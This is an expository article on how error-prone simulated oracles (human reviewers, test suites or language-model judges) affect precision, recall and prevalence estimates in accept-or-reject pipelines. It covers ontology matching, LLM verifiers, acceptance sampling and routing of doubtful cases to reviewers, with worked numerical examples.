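# Simulated error-prone oracles and how their mistakes carry through accept-or-reject pipelines

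## What an accept-or-reject pipeline is and what a simulated oracle stands in for

In an accept-or-reject pipeline, one component makes proposals and a judge accepts or rejects them. A proposal might be a match between entries in two databases, a piece of code or an answer to an exam question. The judge might be a person, a suite of automatic tests or an AI model. Judges make mistakes, and the pipeline can reduce or amplify those mistakes before they reach the final output. To measure this effect, researchers often replace the real judge with a simulated oracle, a program that has the right answers but gives the wrong verdict in a chosen share of cases.

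A *candidate* is a proposal that awaits a verdict, and it is either correct or wrong. The *oracle* is whatever gives the verdict, and despite its name, it can be wrong.

### From proposal to output

The fullest example comes from medical vocabularies. Biologists and clinicians keep their terms in ontologies, structured lists in which each entry has a name, often some synonyms, and a place under broader entries. Combining data indexed under two ontologies requires working out which entries mean the same thing. One standard exercise is to match an ontology of mouse anatomy (2,755 entries) with one of human anatomy (3,313 entries), which gives about nine million possible pairs. A hand-curated list of correct matches contains 1,516 of them.

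The first stage of the pipeline, the *generator*, is matching software that compares names, synonyms and neighbouring entries and proposes candidate pairs. The next stage, *routing*, chooses which candidates the oracle will see. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2026) used a matcher named LogMap, which settles the clear cases itself and sends only the doubtful ones to the oracle. For mouse and human anatomy, it sent 259 pairs. The oracle was a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary English. One sample true-or-false question asks whether "alveolus epithelium" from the mouse list and "Alveolar_Epithelium" from the human list mean the same thing, and includes the broader category of each.

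The oracle's verdict on one pair can also decide others. *User validation in ontology alignment* (Li, Dragisic and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of three competing pairs: "Muscle" with "Muscle", "Muscle" with "Muscle Tissue", and "Striated Muscle Tissue" with "Muscle Tissue". If the oracle accepts the pair of identical names, a system that allows each entry only one partner can drop "Muscle" with "Muscle Tissue" without consulting the oracle. Such *inferred decisions* save the reviewer time, but they also allow *error propagation*, in which a wrong verdict causes further wrong decisions about candidates the oracle never judged. The final output contains the pairs the matcher accepted on its own, the pairs the oracle accepted, and any pairs the system inferred from the oracle's verdicts.

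Software testing usually has a shorter pipeline. A programmer or a language model writes a candidate program, and a test suite runs it on selected inputs and checks the results. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and if it is divisible by 100, it must also be divisible by 400. A candidate that checks only for divisibility by 4 gives the right answer for 2024 and 2000 but the wrong one for 1900. A suite that tests only 2024 and 2000 will accept this program, while a suite that also tests 1900 will reject it. In this pipeline every candidate goes to the oracle, and the verdict on one program normally doesn't determine whether the next is accepted.

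In the third case, one model judges another's answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the two models the solver and the verifier. The solver answers a problem in a subject such as mathematics or logic. The verifier reads the problem and the answer, writes out its reasoning and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". In one experiment, the solver kept producing answers until the verifier accepted one, up to ten attempts. If the verifier rejected all ten, the last answer was kept.

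The three pipelines differ in what follows a rejection. A rejected vocabulary pair is discarded, so a correct pair rejected by mistake is missing from the output. A rejected program usually goes back to whoever wrote it. In the solver-verifier setting, a rejected answer triggers a new attempt, which may be better or worse. The harm from the same oracle mistake can therefore vary greatly between pipelines.

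### Verdict against truth

Four symbols are enough to describe what goes into the oracle and how it errs:

- *p*, the share of candidates shown to the oracle that are correct (statisticians call it the base rate or prevalence);
- *t*, the true-accept rate, or the share of correct candidates that the oracle accepts (also sensitivity, or true positive rate);
- *f*, the false-accept rate, or the share of wrong candidates that the oracle accepts (also false positive rate, or one minus specificity);
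- *e*, a single error rate for an oracle that is equally likely to err on correct and on wrong candidates, so that *t* = 1 − *e* and *f* = *e*.

Combining the verdict with the truth gives four possible outcomes. The table shows each outcome's share of all judged candidates. It also shows the counts for the 259 doubtful anatomy pairs, as judged by the best-performing language model that Lushnei and colleagues tested. These counts are calculated from the rates they report.

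| | Oracle accepts | Oracle rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate is correct | true accept: *pt* (157 pairs) | false reject: *p*(1 − *t*) (8 pairs) |
| Candidate is wrong | false accept: (1 − *p*)*f* (24 pairs) | true reject: (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) (70 pairs) |

Of the 259 pairs, 165 were correct, so *p* was 0.64. The model accepted 157 of the correct pairs, so *t* was 0.95, and 24 of the 94 wrong pairs, so *f* was 0.26. No single *e* describes this oracle well, because its overall error rate was 12% but it erred about five times as often on wrong pairs as on correct ones. Simulations very often use one symmetric *e* anyway, because it is simple to set and report.

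The words "positive" and "negative" can have opposite meanings in the original literature. In work on verifiers, a false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. Software testers tend to use the terms the other way round, because they treat finding a fault as the positive event. In *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026), for instance, a false negative is a failed test mistakenly reported as passed, which is a false accept in the table above. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* avoids the clash by using "miss" when the tester believes a faulty program has passed and "false alarm" when the tester believes a sound program has failed. "False accept" and "false reject" are safer because they name the verdict.

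The measures of the finished output are older than any of this work and come from information retrieval. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. *Recall* is the share of all correct answers that the final output contains. The *F-measure* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values being averaged. An output with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F-measure of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

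The oracle's *t* can differ widely from the recall of the final output, as the anatomy task shows. The language model accepted 95% of the correct pairs it saw, but recall was only 0.84. The model saw just 165 of the 1,516 correct pairs and could not recover those that the matcher had never proposed or had rejected by itself. Precision was 87% among the 181 pairs the model accepted but 96% in the whole output, because most output pairs were easy ones that never went to the oracle. The pipeline's "error rate" could therefore mean the share of wrong pairs the oracle accepted (26%), the share of its verdicts that were wrong (12%), the share of its accepted pairs that were wrong (13%) or the share of output pairs that were wrong (4%).

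### What researchers mean by an oracle

The term "oracle" comes from software testing. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces "test oracle" to a 1978 publication by William Howden and defines it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the program under test. The paper also describes an idealised oracle, the *ground truth*, which always gives the right answer but which, it says, nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. An actual oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right (*f* = 0 in the notation above) and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right (*t* = 1). Barr and colleagues hold that test oracles cannot in general be both.

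The difficulty of getting a reliable oracle is called the *oracle problem*. Anybody can look up the right answers for a leap-year function, but for most real programs nobody has them in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers therefore settle for substitutes: a condition that every output must meet, a second program that should agree with the first, or, more recently, a language model's judgment. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that language models write or act as, and found that just over half reach a verdict without a written specification of what the program should do.

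Ontology researchers borrowed the word "oracle" and widened its meaning. Lushnei and colleagues use it for any external party, whether a domain expert or an automated engine, that can assess if a given pair is correct. This sense fits all three pipelines.

### Why simulate the reviewer

A *simulated oracle* needs *reference answers*, the labels that researchers treat as the truth when they score the pipeline. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which has provided shared tests of matching software since 2004, built a simulated oracle for its *Interactive Track* (2013). A matcher could call a function with two entries and a proposed relation between them. The function simulated a user who never erred by looking the pair up in the reference answers and returning true or false.

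In 2015 Li and colleagues made the simulated user give false replies at random, with a probability that the organisers set in advance at 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. The user also has what they call a "fixed mind", meaning that it gives the same reply, right or wrong, whenever the matcher asks about the same pair. Otherwise a matcher could repeat its questions and take the majority answer, which would make the effect of the errors harder to measure. An oracle built this way is a *fixed-answer oracle*.

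One obvious reason to simulate an oracle is the effort that human validation takes. Li and colleagues describe the work as mentally demanding and exhausting. Alignments often contain thousands or tens of thousands of pairs, and few people are competent to check them. To compare six matchers fairly at four error rates, the same experts would have to repeat the validation several times without remembering earlier rounds. A simulated oracle can answer any number of questions while the matcher runs.

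A second obstacle, which money would not remove, is that nobody knows a human reviewer's true error rate. Measuring it requires correct answers for comparison, and in this field the only practical source of those is the consensus of an expert panel. Li and colleagues doubt that this comparison is a fair test of a person, because it does not separate mistakes from cases in which the reviewer understood the question and knowingly disagreed with the panel. A simulated oracle's error rate is known because the experimenter sets it.

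An experimenter can also change a simulated oracle's error rate while keeping the matcher, the ontologies and the reference answers the same. Getting a worse human reviewer means finding a different person, who will also differ in speed, knowledge and the particular pairs he or she gets wrong. Which of the simulated verdicts are false still depends on chance, so OAEI (2018) ran each system ten times and averaged the results for each error rate.

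These gains come with a loss of realism, which the researchers acknowledge. Li and colleagues write that uniformly distributed random errors are unrealistic because some pairs are harder for people than others. The reference answers also have faults, as Lushnei and colleagues point out, so a simulated oracle with a 0% error rate always agrees with those answers but may still be wrong. Simulated oracles are still useful for studying how a pipeline responds to errors, but these limitations matter much more if someone reads the results as a forecast of what a particular team of experts would achieve.

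### Random and systematic error

An error rate measures how many verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. *Noise*, a textbook chapter on inconsistency in human decisions, uses a bathroom scale to distinguish random from systematic error. A scale that gives a different reading each time its owner steps on it has a random error, while one that always reads four kilograms too heavy has a systematic error. Averaging ten readings reduces the random error but doesn't change the systematic one.

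A *random error* in a verdict is independent of the candidate and of any earlier verdict on it. A reviewer who accidentally clicks the wrong button once in twenty clicks makes random errors, and a second review will probably correct them. A *systematic error* depends on features of the candidate, so it recurs on the same candidate and on others like it. For example, the leap-year suite without the year 1900 accepts every program that ignores the century rule, every time it runs. A *blind spot* is a set of wrong candidates that an oracle accepts every time.

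Systematic errors can at least be explained. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* observes that when a shooting team's shots all miss on the same side, one suspects a bent gunsight, while widely scattered shots suggest no particular cause. A developer who notices the missing year can add it to the tests, but the only remedy for a slipping finger is to check again.

The fixed-answer oracle falls between the two. It errs on candidates chosen at random, regardless of their features, but repeats the same error each time it is asked about the same candidate. It therefore differs from an oracle with fresh random errors only when a pipeline queries a candidate more than once.

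An oracle's error rate does not by itself determine how accurate the output is. Accuracy also depends on the share of correct candidates, which candidates reach the oracle, the pattern of its mistakes, and what the system infers from those mistakes. The anatomy figures already suggest that 10% wrong verdicts do not simply make the output 10% wrong. Experiments with simulated users also give no universal error rate at which validation stops helping. Li and colleagues report that it still helps up to an error rate of about 20%, but that the exact limit depends on the matcher and how it uses the replies. OAEI's *Interactive Track* (2023) cites a 2012 study in which simulated users who erred 30% of the time left the results no better than no users at all.

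## How one verdict per candidate turns an error rate into final accuracy

In the simplest pipeline, the oracle gives each candidate one verdict, and the system keeps what it accepts and discards the rest. The accuracy of the output then depends only on *p*, *t* and *f*. With one verdict per candidate, random and systematic mistakes lead to the same accuracy if they reject the same number of correct candidates and accept the same number of wrong ones.

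### From error rate to precision

The acceptance rate, *s*, is the share of the whole pile of candidates that the oracle accepts, true accepts and false accepts together:

*s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Precision is the part of this sum that comes from correct candidates:

precision = *pt* / *s*

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidates are correct and the oracle misjudges 10% of each group. It accepts 180 correct candidates and 80 wrong ones, so precision is 180/260, or 69%. Precision is lower than the 90% of verdicts that are right because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones four to one. At an error rate of 30%, the oracle accepts 140 correct candidates and 240 wrong ones. Precision drops to 37%, so most accepted candidates are wrong even though 70% of the verdicts are right.

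The same two oracles look far better when 800 of the 1,000 candidates are correct:

| Correct candidates | Error rate *e* | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 180 | 80 | 20 | 69% |
| 200 | 30% | 140 | 240 | 60 | 37% |
| 800 | 10% | 720 | 20 | 80 | 97% |
| 800 | 30% | 560 | 60 | 240 | 90% |

Dividing the correct accepted share by the wrong accepted share gives the odds that an accepted candidate is correct:

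odds after acceptance = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*

The first factor describes the candidates and the second describes the oracle. With 200 correct candidates, the odds start at 1 to 4. An oracle with a 10% error rate multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives 9 to 4, or 69% again.

This form makes it easy to work backwards from a target. A precision of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the odds start at 1 to 4, the oracle needs a *t*/*f* of 76, so even if it accepts every correct candidate, it can accept at most 1.3% of the wrong ones. If the odds start at 4 to 1, it can accept up to 21% of the wrong ones.

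Acceptance raises the odds only if *t* is greater than *f*. In 1978, the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen argued that a medical procedure that fails this condition should not be called a test, according to *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues.

For models that check other models' answers, Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as precision minus the solver's own accuracy, which is *p* in the notation used here. The oracle that errs 10% of the time has a gain of 49 percentage points when 200 candidates are correct, but only 17 when 800 are. The much worse oracle, with its 30% error rate, also has a gain of 17 points when 200 are correct. Verifier gain therefore depends on both the solver and the verifier, and it does not measure how many correct answers the verifier rejects. Those rejections matter little if the solver can try again,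 but a lot if rejected candidates are permanently discarded.

### Which mistakes matter more

The share of all verdicts that are wrong is *p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. This share depends mostly on the false-accept rate *f* when *p* is low and on the false-reject rate 1 − *t* when *p* is high.

If there is money to halve only one error rate of the oracle with 10% errors, the effect of each choice depends on how many candidates in the pile are correct. With 200 correct candidates, halving the false-accept rate keeps out 40 wrong ones and raises precision from 69% to 82%, while halving the false-reject rate lets through 10 more correct ones and raises precision only to 70%. With 800 correct candidates, halving the false-accept rate keeps out 10 wrong ones, while halving the false-reject rate lets through 40 more correct ones. Precision stays between 97% and 99% in either case, so the benefit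 of fewer false rejects shows up in recall, which rises from 90% to 95% of the correct candidates in the pile.

Knowing *p* and the overall error rate is not enough to determine precision and recall. Two reviewers could each give 100 wrong verdicts on the pile with 200 correct candidates and still differ on both measures. A lenient reviewer who accepts all 200 correct candidates and 100 wrong ones has 67% precision and 100% recall. A strict reviewer who accepts 100 correct candidates and nothing else has 100% precision and 50% recall. The lenient reviewer has the higher F-measure, 0.80 compared with 0.67, but someone who deploys code patches without further checks might well prefer the strict one.

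### When a reviewer is worth having

A reviewer should at least do better than no reviewer. Without one, and with no other information about individual candidates, the system can accept everything, which is right for a share *p* of candidates, or reject everything, which is right for 1 − *p*. A reviewer with a symmetric error rate is right for 1 − *e*. Counting right decisions, the reviewer beats both blanket policies only if

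*e* < the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*

If 200 or 800 of the 1,000 candidates are correct, a reviewer must err less than 20% of the time to beat the better blanket policy (accepting or rejecting everything), which makes 800 right decisions. The reviewer who errs 10% of the time makes 900. The one who errs 30% of the time makes 700, so ignoring that reviewer would improve accuracy. Being more accurate than a coin toss is enough to make a reviewer useful only when the candidates are evenly split between correct and incorrect.

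Even if *t* and *f* don't mirror each other, the reviewer beats rejecting everything if it accepts more correct candidates than wrong ones, which means its precision is above one half. It beats accepting everything if it rejects more wrong candidates than correct ones. The language model in the anatomy task comfortably meets both conditions.

The limit on a reviewer's error rate is different when output is scored by F-measure, which doesn't count correct rejections. Rejecting everything scores zero, so a reviewer has to beat accepting everything. If the judged pile is the whole output, accepting everything has an F-measure of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), and a symmetric reviewer beats it when *e* is below (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). This limit is 44% with 200 correct candidates and 17% with 800. On the pile with 200 correct, the reviewer with 30% errors raises the F-measure from 0.33 to 0.48, despite being useless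 by count of right decisions. Two studies that use different measures can therefore disagree about whether the same reviewer helps without either being wrong.

Counting decisions also treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, list what each one costs a manufacturer. A false reject sends a good part to be scrapped or reworked. A false accept can bring product failure, warranty claims and lost customers. Let *A* be the cost of one false accept and *R* the cost of one false reject. Accepting everything costs (1 − *p*)*A* per candidate on average, rejecting everything costs *pR*, and a symmetric reviewer costs *e* times the sum of the two. The reviewer is therefore cheaper than both policies if

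*e* < the smaller of *pR* and (1 − *p*)*A*, divided by their sum

When *A* = *R*, this is the earlier rule. When the costs differ, the limit can change a lot. Suppose again that 200 of the 1,000 candidates are correct. If losing a correct candidate costs four times as much as letting a wrong one through, the limit rises to 50%, and even the reviewer with 30% errors is useful, because its mistakes cost 480 units while accepting everything or rejecting everything costs 800. If letting a wrong candidate through costs ten times as much as losing a correct one, the limit falls to 2.4%. The mistakes of the reviewer with 10% errors then cost 820 units, while rejecting everything costs 200.

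The cost of the reviewer's time also counts on the reviewer's side of the comparison. In the example where the cost is 480 with review and 800 without, reviewing is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.32 units per candidate. Making the same comparison for individual candidates instead of the whole pile helps decide which ones to send for review.

### Estimating the share correct from the verdicts

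All of this assumes that *p* is known, but people often use an oracle to find *p*. For example, a developer may ask one language model to grade another's answers to learn what share of them are correct. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the condition, and gave a correction. The obvious estimate for the developer, the share of answers the grader accepts, has the same problem.

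It comes from rearranging the acceptance rate as *s* = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*). As *p* goes from 0 to 1, *s* moves in a straight line from *f* to *t*. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*s* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*)

In the first example the oracle accepted 260 of 1,000 candidates. The correction turns 26% into (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 20%, the true share.

The raw acceptance rate is too high when few candidates are correct and too low when most are. False accepts and false rejects cancel out when the share of correct candidates is *p* = *f*/(*f* + 1 − *t*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for any model above that, so a weak model and a strong one look closer together than they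 are.

The cancelling point also explains a pattern in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers. The researchers used a language model to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, and estimated the model's *t* at 87.1% and its *f* at 3.2%. These rates put the cancelling point at almost exactly 20%. Pairs of AI reviewers had a raw agreement rate of around 20%, so correcting for the model's errors changed it by less than one percentage point. The correction had a larger effect on pairs that included a human reviewer, whose raw rates were around 5 to 8%. It reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

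As *t* approaches *f*, the correction breaks down. If the two are equal, the oracle accepts the same fraction of every pile, so its acceptance rate carries no information about *p* and the formula divides by zero. Trouble starts well before that. When *t* and *f* are known exactly and the oracle judges *n* candidates, the standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) / (*t* − *f*)

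With 1,000 candidates and a true share of 20%, this comes to 1.7 percentage points for an oracle with a 10% error rate, 3.8 points at 30%, and 16 points at 45%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the denominator as Youden's J, a standard summary of how good a test is, and notes that confidence intervals can widen sharply when J is small. The paper also considers an alternative, PPI++, which averages a small set of human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust that average. PPI++ does not divide by *t* − *f* and can give a poor judge little weight.

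*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the correction assumes a judge better than random guessing. Edwards and colleagues point out that it also works for a test that is reliably worse than chance, where *t* is lower than *f*. The algebra supports this, since an oracle known to be wrong nine times out of ten is as informative as one that is right nine times out of ten. In practice, the correction is risky when *t* and *f* are so close that nobody can be sure which is larger.

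In practice, someone has to estimate *t* and *f* from candidates whose true status is known, and having too few of them can make the result unreliable. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the group of 32. If none of them had tested positive, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been below zero.

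A negative share is impossible, so it shows that the assumed error rates do not fit the observed acceptance rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reported negative shares when it used a language model to judge whether recommended items were really in a catalogue. For the film data, the researchers had only three labelled items from outside the catalogue for estimating the judge's specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. They kept the raw rates as their main result, which seems right.

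A judge that misses most faults makes the defect rate look lower than it is. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) found only about a fifth of the defects in conversations where AI agents handled transactions. If such a judge reports a defect in 10% of cases, the correction formula puts the true rate between 29% and 56%. The paper treats this range as only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula needs the judge's recall for each turn of a conversation and the paper measured recall by type of defect.

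The correction also works only if the error rates measured on the validation set hold for the new candidates. Lu and colleagues found that strong solvers, when used as verifiers, were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family. A false-accept rate measured on one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another's, which would make the correction wrong too.

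### Inspectors who err in acceptance sampling

Industrial statisticians met the same problem in factories, with the complication that a few verdicts decide whether thousands of items are accepted. In *acceptance sampling*, a buyer has a random sample of *n* parts from a large lot inspected. If the inspector finds no more than *c* defective parts, the buyer accepts the whole lot, and otherwise rejects it. A sampling plan's *operating characteristic curve* plots the chance that a lot passes against its true share of defective parts. A good plan has a steep curve, so good lots nearly always pass and bad ones nearly always fail.

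International standards for these plans traditionally assume that inspectors make no mistakes, as Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, point out. An inspector who does make mistakes responds to an apparent defect rate, which mixes the defective parts he or she catches with the good parts he or she wrongly condemns:

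apparent defect rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *t*)

This is simply 1 − *s*, the share of items the inspector rejects. For a sample that is small compared with the lot, the chance that the lot passes is the binomial probability of at most *c* rejections among *n* items:

P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *x*) (1 − *s*)^*x* *s*^(*n* − *x*), summed over *x* from 0 to *c*

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* items from *n*.

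For a numerical case, Khan and Duffuaa take a plan from a 1973 paper by Collins, Case and Bennett. The lot holds 4,000 items, the sample 150, and the buyer tolerates up to five defects. The inspector condemns 1% of good items, misses 15% of defective ones, or does both. Putting these values into the formula gives the following chances of passing for a fairly good lot and a bad one:

| Inspector | Lot with 2% defective | Lot with 6% defective |
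|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 92% | 11% |
| Condemns 1% of good items | 71% | 5% |
| Misses 15% of defective items | 96% | 22% |
| Does both | 78% | 10% |

Wrongly condemning 1% of good items raises the good lot's chance of rejection far more than missing 15% of defective items lowers it. Good items outnumber defective ones by 49 to 1 in that lot, so the inspector wrongly condemns about three times as many items as he or she misses. The supplier's risk of having a good lot rejected rises from 8% to 22%. Misses matter more to the buyer because on their own they double the chance that the bad lot is accepted.

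Maisano and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that inspection errors flatten the curve, so plans pass bad lots and fail good lots more often than their designers expect. With the error rates in this example, good suppliers bear most of the harm. The two errors cancel out at a defect rate of 6.25%, and only lots worse than that become more likely to pass. Even at 8% defective, the chance of passing rises only from 1.7% to 2.2%.

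Whether an inspection error does harm can depend on what happens to rejected lots. Khan and Duffuaa consider plans in which the inspector then checks every item in a rejected lot. Under these plans, wrongly condemning good items sends more lots to full inspection, which raises the workload but lowers the share of defective items that reach the customer. Missing defective items reduces the workload and lets more defects out, whatever the quality of the incoming lot, so the more dangerous error looks like a saving if only inspection costs are counted.

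A statistician who knows the error rates can allow for them. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, worked out sampling plans that minimise cost when the inspector makes mistakes, and calculated the penalty for using a plan designed for a perfect inspector. But most such calculations treat the error rates as constants. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* (1978) reported that, in many studies, both rates changed systematically with the quality of the incoming items, their complexity and the type of fault. If so, *t* and *f* depend partly on *p*, and an inspector whose error rates were measured on a training batch with half the items faulty may have quite different rates on a production line where faults are rare.

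## Choosing which candidates go to the reviewer

By the break-even condition, a reviewer who errs 10% of the time improves a pile of candidates only if between 10% and 90% of them are correct. Most systems give each candidate a score, so they can apply the same condition to each one, accept or reject the clear cases automatically, and send only the doubtful ones to the reviewer.

### The routing rule

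Let *q* be the score, the system's estimate of the chance that a candidate is correct. Without a reviewer, the system should accept the candidate if *q* is above one half and reject it otherwise. An acceptance is wrong with probability 1 − *q* and a rejection with probability *q*, so the automatic decision errs with the smaller of the two. A reviewer errs with probability *e* and also takes time. Let *c* be the cost of one review, measured in errors, so that *c* = 0.05 means that twenty reviews cost as much as one wrong decision. A review pays when

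the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q* > *e* + *c*

With *e* = 10% and *c* = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.15, so the reviewer should see candidates that score between 0.15 and 0.85.

Ignoring a fairly good reviewer can make sense when a candidate scores 0.95. Out of 1,000 such candidates, this reviewer would reject 95 of the 950 correct ones and 45 of the 50 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the rejections would be mistakes.

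The range narrows as the reviewer's error rate rises. At the same cost, it is 0.25 to 0.75 at an error rate of 20% and 0.35 to 0.65 at 30%, and at 45% no candidate is worth reviewing.

If the reviewer's two error rates differ, its chance of error on a candidate is *q*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *q*)*f*, which replaces *e* in the rule. The language model in the anatomy task accepted 95% of correct pairs (*t* = 0.95) and 26% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.26). If its reviews cost nothing, they would be worth using on pairs with scores between 0.21 and 0.94. This range reaches closer to 1 than to 0 because the model rarely rejects a correct pair, so it can safely check pairs that already look right, but it accepts too many wrong pairs to be much use on those that look wrong.

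Researchers in machine learning study this problem as *learning to defer*, in which a classifier either answers a question or hands it to an expert. The expert gives an answer instead of a verdict on a candidate, but the comparison is the same. According to Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the best policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that case. This is the routing rule with no penalty for reviews and an error rate that can vary from case to case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds a penalty for each query, which in one image-labelling experiment is the expert's error plus 0.05. The three simulated experts in that experiment are good at different categories, so the system also has to choose which one to ask.

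### When the scores are wrong

The rule assumes that scores are *calibrated*, meaning that 95% of the candidates with a score of 0.95 are correct. If only 75% of them are, the system still accepts them all without review and is wrong 25% of the time, when a review would have reduced the error rate to 10%. Scores can also be too cautious. If candidates that score 0.7 are correct 95% of the time, sending them to the reviewer raises their error rate from 5% to 10% and adds the cost of the reviews.

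A system could use the reviewer's verdicts to estimate how reliable its scores are, but it gets verdicts only on the candidates it sends. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied this problem with a language model whose confidence level depends on how many of its repeated answers to a question agree. If the model is right 70% of the time at some level, there is a 34% chance that the first three answers the reviewer checks at that level are all correct. A system that relies on the raw average will then estimate the accuracy at 100%, stop sending such answers, and get no more verdicts that could correct the estimate.

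The algorithm instead uses a cautious lower limit on the accuracy at each level. In a run of 50,000 questions, three correct answers out of three give a lower limit of only about 1%, so the reviews continue until there is much more evidence. However, the method assumes that reviewers are always right. A reviewer with a 10% error rate would approve only 86% of the answers at a level where 95% are correct. A system that treated these verdicts as the truth would underestimate the model's accuracy and ask for too many reviews.

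### Two thresholds and a reviewer who errs

Murić and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, simulated routing with two cut-offs. The system rejects candidates below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to a person. Each run had 10,000 candidates with randomly drawn scores. The researchers paired 30 lower cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.50 with 30 upper ones between 0.50 and 0.99, and repeated each of the 900 pairs 100 times.

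The researchers drew the scores from a mixture of two beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(15, 2) peaks near 1 and Beta(2, 15) peaks near 0. This imitates the matching software they had worked with, whose scores were usually fairly close to one end or the other. In the main case, half the scores came from each distribution. With a fifth of the candidates under review, the best F-measure was about 0.93. Precision rose quickly with a little review and then levelled off, while recall improved more slowly. Beyond a moderate amount of review, checking more candidates improved the results very little.

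The framework's formal objective, the expected number of correct candidates accepted, is less informative than the F-measure. It counts a correct candidate above the lower cut-off whether the system or the reviewer accepts it, so the upper cut-off does not affect the total. The F-measure, unlike this objective, penalises false accepts.

Murić and Minton also tried mixtures weighted towards high or low scores, and concluded that a system with mostly low scores needs much more review because it is less confident. This explanation doesn't hold for the 70/30 weights they give, because both curves are equally far from one half, so automatic decisions are right 88% of the time in all three mixtures. The F-measure without review still ranges from 0.91 for mostly high scores to 0.82 for mostly low ones, because it ignores correct rejections.

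All these results assume perfect calibration and a reviewer who never makes mistakes. The score distributions are simple enough to recompute the main case with a reviewer who sometimes makes them. The table gives the share of final decisions that are correct, which equals the F-measure in this balanced case.

| Share reviewed | Scores sent to review | Perfect reviewer | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
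| None | none | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 14% | 0.20 to 0.80 | 91.9% | 90.5% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 0.18 to 0.82 | 93.0% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| 51% | 0.10 to 0.90 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| All | 0 to 1 | 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

With a perfect reviewer, sending more candidates to review always improves accuracy, though by a shrinking amount. With a 10% error rate, accuracy peaks when about half the candidates are reviewed and then falls, because the reviewer starts to overturn correct automatic decisions. With a 20% error rate, accuracy peaks when 14% are reviewed, and the total gain is less than one percentage point. A manager who plans the workload from the perfect-reviewer column could easily pay for reviews that make the output worse.

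### Harder cases in the queue

Routing also changes the share of correct pairs the reviewer receives. In the anatomy task, 64% of the pairs in the queue were correct, compared with about 97% of those the matcher accepted by itself. A reviewer with the same error rate would therefore have lower precision on the queue than on the accepted pairs.

That error rate may be higher for candidates in the queue, because the cases that confuse the software may also confuse people. Suppose a reviewer errs on 1% of easy candidates and 21% of hard ones. A trial with four easy candidates for every hard one would give an error rate of 5%, but if the queue holds only hard ones, the true rate there is 21%. In the simulation above, reviewing a fifth of the candidates would produce a gain of 3.8 percentage points at a 5% error rate, about half a point at 21%, and nothing at 24%. Anyone who sets the cut-offs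 should therefore measure the reviewer's error rate on candidates from the queue.

Simulations often leave out this dependence on difficulty. Mou and colleagues built simulated experts from the records of three people labelling photographs. Each simulated expert's accuracy changed over 50 images as the real person's had, but did not depend on the image. Mou and colleagues then replayed the real answers to check this simplification. Their time-aware system, which estimates how reliable the expert is at each point, beat an ordinary deferral system by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points in the simulation, and by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points with the real answers.

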